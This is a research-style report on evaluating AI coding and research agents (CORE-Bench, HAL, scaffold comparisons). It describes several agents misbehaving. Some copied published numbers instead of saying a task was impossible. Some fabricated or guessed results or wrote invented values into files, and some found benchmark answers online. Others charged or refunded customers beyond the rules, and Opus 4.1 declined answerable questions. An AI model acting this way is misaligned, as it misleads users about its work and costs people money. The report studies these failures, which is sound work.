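Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, objected that CORE-Bench takes all its papers from one highly standardised website, and built an independent set of 221 tasks from 54 papers stored on five sites. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of these tasks right, close to its 92.3% on the corrected CORE-Bench. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%, compared with 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench.

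The gap is wider under CORE-Bench's grading rule, which gives credit only if every answer about a paper is right. By that rule, Claude Code scored 78.0% and Codex 35.8%. Part of the drop comes from the number of questions, about four per paper compared with CORE-Bench's two. The testers also blocked web searches, which Nadgir and colleagues had allowed. Even so, the two agents' CORE-Bench scores gave no reason to expect Codex to do so much worse than Claude Code.

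Alizadeh and colleagues also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, where the right answer was to say so. Both agents got all ten right when they had only the research files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the number printed in the paper. Such copying is a serious fault in a tool for checking whether papers reproduce, and CORE-Bench could not have exposed it because Siegel and colleagues chose only papers whose code works.

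### Agents working with people

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a randomized study of whether an agent saves researchers time. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half award-winning machine-learning papers and half from social science. In 25 of the 50 sessions, the evaluator worked with Codex running GPT-5.4, and in the other 25 without any AI. Papers and access to the agent were assigned to evaluators at random.

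Some papers are harder than others and some people work faster, so the analysis estimates a separate effect for each paper and each evaluator:

log(duration) = *α* + *β* · manual + paper effect + evaluator effect + error

Here "manual" is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. The estimate of *β* was 0.7485, and *e* to that power is 2.11, so manual sessions took 2.11 times as long. The published standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true ratio may be higher, because five manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and no session with the agent did.

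The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. In one of the others, it ran the code on the wrong sample of data until the evaluator told it to check the paper. Evaluators matched the published result in 18 sessions with the agent and 15 without it. The five manual sessions that ran out of time all counted as failures, so the study is better evidence about speed than about correctness.

The five evaluators were also co-authors of the study, and they knew when they had an agent. Someone who expects the agent to help may work a little less hard without it, even unintentionally. The evaluators also chose the papers, although none of them evaluated a paper they had seen during the selection. All five had master's degrees in data science and experience with this kind of work, so the result may not apply to a biologist who rarely writes code. The study also didn't measure what people learn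 about a paper by getting its code to run themselves.

### What a solved benchmark says about automated research

Jack Clark cited CORE-Bench in *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, where he put the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. One of his examples was the rise in CORE-Bench scores from 21.5% to 95.5%. He warned that "all benchmarks have some idiosyncratic flaws" and asked readers to judge the overall trend across many of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, also cites CORE-Bench and describes reproducing research as a prerequisite for original research. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote that article, so the two pieces are not independent opinions.

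The comparison exaggerates the rise somewhat, because the first score came from the automatic grader and the second was corrected manually. With automatic grading for both, the score rose from 21.5% to 77.8%, which is still a very large increase for fifteen months. Anthropic also describes the task as rerunning "everything" behind a paper, but CORE-Bench agents only have to reproduce selected results.

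Siegel and colleagues had called reproduction a first step towards agents that do new research. Several of his co-authors later tested a further step in a study without him. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for computing. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

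The agents did all the engineering, but their judgment was poor. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. However, they dropped their sensible initial ideas after small, weak tests, then wrote up the negative results as findings. One agent tried six signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. When the agents' own AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

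Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, which could have influenced the work. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, but stronger models have come out since. The length of task that agents can handle has also been growing fast. Clark cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that the best model in 2024 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 40 minutes. By May 2026, the best model succeeded that often on tasks that take about 12 hours.

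Clark would not be surprised by the rejections, since he thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. He argues it may not need to, because most progress in AI comes from scaling systems up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that kind of work to bring faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not an explosion. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. CORE-Bench cannot settle that, because a human scientist had already chosen the question and designed the experiment in each of its tasks.

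## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and measuring more than accuracy

CORE-Bench is also one of nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public website where the Princeton group ranks agents by accuracy and cost. The HAL paper came out as a preprint in October 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. According to Kapoor and colleagues, only two of the nine benchmarks had published results for four or more of HAL's models in the same scaffold, so readers could not tell from most published scores which model was better.

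HAL's core is a program that can run any agent on any of the benchmarks. A developer wraps the agent in a short Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The program starts a separate machine for each task, copies in the files, records every call to a model and adds up the tokens and their price. It then passes the answer to the benchmark's scoring code. It can use hundreds of machines at once, which cuts a test from weeks to a few hours. Developers also no longer have to write their own scoring programs, which caused errors in several of the results that "AI Agents That Matter" rechecked.

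The paper reports 21,730 runs, each an attempt by one agent at one task. The runs cover nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, and cost about $40,000 in total. In the conference version, Kapoor and colleagues say they picked the benchmarks from 30 candidates and left out cybersecurity benchmarks because they were difficult to connect to the program.

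Siegel's contribution to HAL is hard to determine because the author list doesn't include individual roles. HAL uses CORE-Bench and its scaffold, CORE-Agent, which he had built with his co-authors. In the December 2025 announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor thanks four members of the HAL team, not including Siegel, for checking the results.

Other conditions can change even when evaluations share a program. Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so tests before and after the switch measured different models. Some agents failed silently when a provider limited their requests, and the scoring code counted those failures as wrong answers. Most of the results come from a single run because repeats were too expensive.

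### What extra spending bought

On many of the benchmarks, the most expensive agents were not the best. AssistantBench consists of questions that take a person several minutes of web browsing to answer. On 33 of them, OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% for $15.15, while Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort scored 13.8% for $779.72. Opus 4.1 scored lower partly because the benchmark includes an instruction not to guess. It sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because of uncertainty about whether the information was sufficient.

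Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, reached the Pareto frontier on only one of the eight benchmarks it ran on. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven of nine, mostly because it was very cheap. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from published research, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached the frontier by scoring 12.8% for 19 cents, though few people would want an agent that fails seven times in eight.

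The paper's best-known result is that higher reasoning effort, which lets a model write more to itself before it acts, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In each comparison, Kapoor and colleagues tested high reasoning against low or no reasoning for one combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The abstract describes the result as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would fail to improve by chance, so 21 of 36 is no evidence of harm. It does show that paying for more reasoning did not reliably produce more right answers. The test was also mild for the Claude models, whose "high" setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

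### Reading the logs

The team also analyzed logs to see how agents had reached their answers. It had 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks, too many to read by hand, so it used Docent, the program later used to help audit CORE-Bench. A researcher writes a rubric for a behavior, such as checking a key result against a second source. A language model applies the rubric to every log and flags the logs that match, and the researcher revises the rubric if the flags look wrong. The team then checked 116 flagged logs by hand and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were right, depending on the benchmark. It did not measure how many cases Docent had missed.

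Some agents found the answers online. One AssistantBench question asked for the closest place to eat near a certain state park still open at 11pm on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across the benchmark's data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, with the answer "McDonald's" beside the question. Agents found an answer this way eight times, though in two of the three examples the paper prints, the agent carried on without using it. The paper's abstract says the agents were "searching for the benchmark", which sounds more deliberate than the logs suggest. In one case, described by Kirgis (2025) in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, the dataset simply turned up in a web search.

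Other agents made up results. On CORE-Bench, o4-mini could not run a simulation comparing two scheduling methods, so it named the one it expected to use more energy. DeepSeek V3 failed to run a paper's script and wrote invented values into a file.

The most worrying examples come from TAU-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk. GPT-5 paid for a booking with the wrong payment method. Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. An agent that makes such an error gets an accuracy score of zero, the same as an agent that declines to act, even though only the error costs somebody money.

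These airline examples all come from a scaffold whose results the team later discarded. TAU-bench's official code includes a file of worked examples to show the model, and the team found by analyzing logs that the file contained tasks from the test itself. By then the team had spent about $1,000 on the runs. The logs are still good evidence that models can make such mistakes, but they can't show how often an agent without the leaked examples would make them.

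Docent also flagged obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a crashing browser or a software library that would not install, in at least 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. A more capable agent may have been able to overcome some of these obstacles, since broken installations stopped many agents on CORE-Bench in 2025, but stronger agents got past nearly all of them a year later.

### A better model with a lower score

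HAL's design assumed that one scaffold could serve every model. If CORE-Agent gave all models the same tools and instructions, any large difference in their scores would come from the models. In November 2025 the team tested the new Claude Opus 4.5 this way, and it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Carlini then ran both models in Claude Code. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives these results, before any manual regrading:

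| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |

Starting from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, changing only the model reduced the number of tasks solved by four, out of 45. Changing only the scaffold also reduced it by four, but changing both increased it by twelve. The scaffold's effect can't be summarized in a single number because it depended on the model. Switching scaffolds lowered the total by four tasks with Opus 4.1 and raised it by 16 with the other model.

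Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also cost much less per solved task. It solved 35 tasks for $87.16, or about $2.49 each, while Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent solved 23 for $412.42, or about $17.93 each. These figures ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated input, so an agent that reuses its earlier text would have cost less than shown. In later tests CORE-Agent did not use those discounts, so the true gap may be wider. Each figure comes from one run, and the table dates from about December 2025, with no models newer than November.

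Kapoor offered two possible explanations in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. But the older Claude Sonnet 4 also gained from Claude Code, rising from 33% to 47%, so tuning of the 4.5 models can't fully explain the results. And in June 2026 the even stronger Opus 4.6 got every task right in CORE-Agent, so the instructions don't hold back strong models in general.

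The gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code had also shrunk for Opus 4.5 by then. On the corrected benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found that the model scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The tasks and grading had changed since the 2025 comparison, so the two results aren't exactly comparable, but the earlier 36-point gap was probably not a fixed property of the two scaffolds.

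Kapoor said the team had always known the assumption might fail one day. The team considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models and asking outside developers for good ones. Kapoor also called on AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every score they publish. He expected the trend to favour those companies because, unlike independent scaffold developers, they can train a model to work with their own tools.

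### What still differed once the scores were tied

By June 2026 the best agents' accuracy scores on the corrected CORE-Bench were too close to tell the agents apart. Nadgir and colleagues argue against discarding a benchmark at that point, because agents with the same score can differ in other ways that matter to users.

Cost is the simplest measure beyond accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both got 38 of 39 tasks right in OpenAI's Codex tool, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. They would tie in an accuracy ranking, but the difference in cost would matter to a buyer with thousands of papers to check.

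Agents also judged their own work poorly. The team ran five OpenAI models in Codex five more times each and asked for a confidence rating at the end of every run. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. Even low ratings could help a user decide which answers to check first if they were lower for wrong answers, but no agent's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than random guessing. Confidence was lower in runs where more commands failed, but failed commands were unrelated to the final result. The sample had so few wrong answers that the team could have missed a weak ability to spot them.

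The scaffold still mattered a great deal for some models. Judging from the logs, GPT-5.4 probably did much better in Codex than in CORE-Agent because of how it responded when the original code broke. In Codex it usually found the cause and made a small repair, while in CORE-Agent it more often abandoned the code and tried something else. Across all the scaffolds, small repairs succeeded 95.2% of the time and rewrites from scratch 67.8%. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so it probably wasn't just a result of agents rewriting code more often on hard tasks.

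GPT-5.4 handled one task differently in CORE-Agent and in Codex. The task asked for a classifier's AUC, a standard measure of how well it tells two groups apart. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data were broken. Instead of repairing them, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, the model hit a crash, traced it to a file path that was too long, changed one setting and finished the run.

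Even the version of a scaffold can affect the score. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in Codex version 0.122 than in the later version 0.130.0, where it ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. A company that discloses only "GPT-5.1 in Codex" therefore omits the scaffold version, which can change the score more than a new model would.

### Whose scaffold makes a fair test

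The Opus 4.5 episode supports the objection that a standard scaffold, as in HAL's original design, can badly understate what the best models can do. Anyone who relied on the leaderboard in late November 2025 would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4.1 at reproducing papers. This kind of error matters most when evaluators need to know the limit of a model's abilities, as in a safety test.

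Testing each model in its developer's own scaffold avoids this but makes the scores harder to interpret. The model and the scaffold change together, so nobody can tell which of them produced a gain. Claude Code is also proprietary, which limits what outsiders can learn about its contribution. The June 2026 runs include both kinds of test:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
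|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 19 tasks. GPT-5.4 leads by one task both in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies, and when each model runs in its developer's scaffold. A shared scaffold is a fair test only if it suits the models about equally well, and a tester who uses just one scaffold can't tell whether it does. Running each model in several scaffolds costs more, but it is the only one of these designs that would have exposed the problem with Opus 4.5. Someone buying a finished agent can just compare the products as sold.

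The table's comparison is also not fully controlled, because reasoning settings varied between scaffolds and CORE-Agent had five hours per task while the others had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer when time ran out, so some of CORE-Agent's lead with that model may come from the longer limit.

Equal scores can also hide different abilities. Opus 4.5 got 32 tasks right in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but in each scaffold it solved six tasks that it missed in the other. Choosing the best scaffold for each task after the fact would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. Some of that gain is luck, since taking the best of several runs in a single scaffold would also raise the score.

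### From new models to reliability

HAL no longer tests new models. The team planned in the HAL paper to keep adding them for two years, but it has paused these updates to concentrate on reliability, according to a notice on the site's home page, *HAL*. The page lists a total of 26,597 runs, about 4,900 more than the paper. The latest entry in *Insights*, the site's list of announcements, is Kapoor's note of 3 December 2025, so by late 2026 the leaderboard was about a year behind and of little use for choosing a current model. The program behind it remained in use, and Nadgir and colleagues ran their June 2026 tests on it.

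The reliability work began without Siegel. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes, and whether it fails in predictable ways. The paper's announcement reports tests of 14 models on two benchmarks, which showed that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability. The June 2026 runs on CORE-Bench were somewhat more encouraging, since the most accurate of the five models was also the most consistent, but five models from one company are too few to establish a trend.
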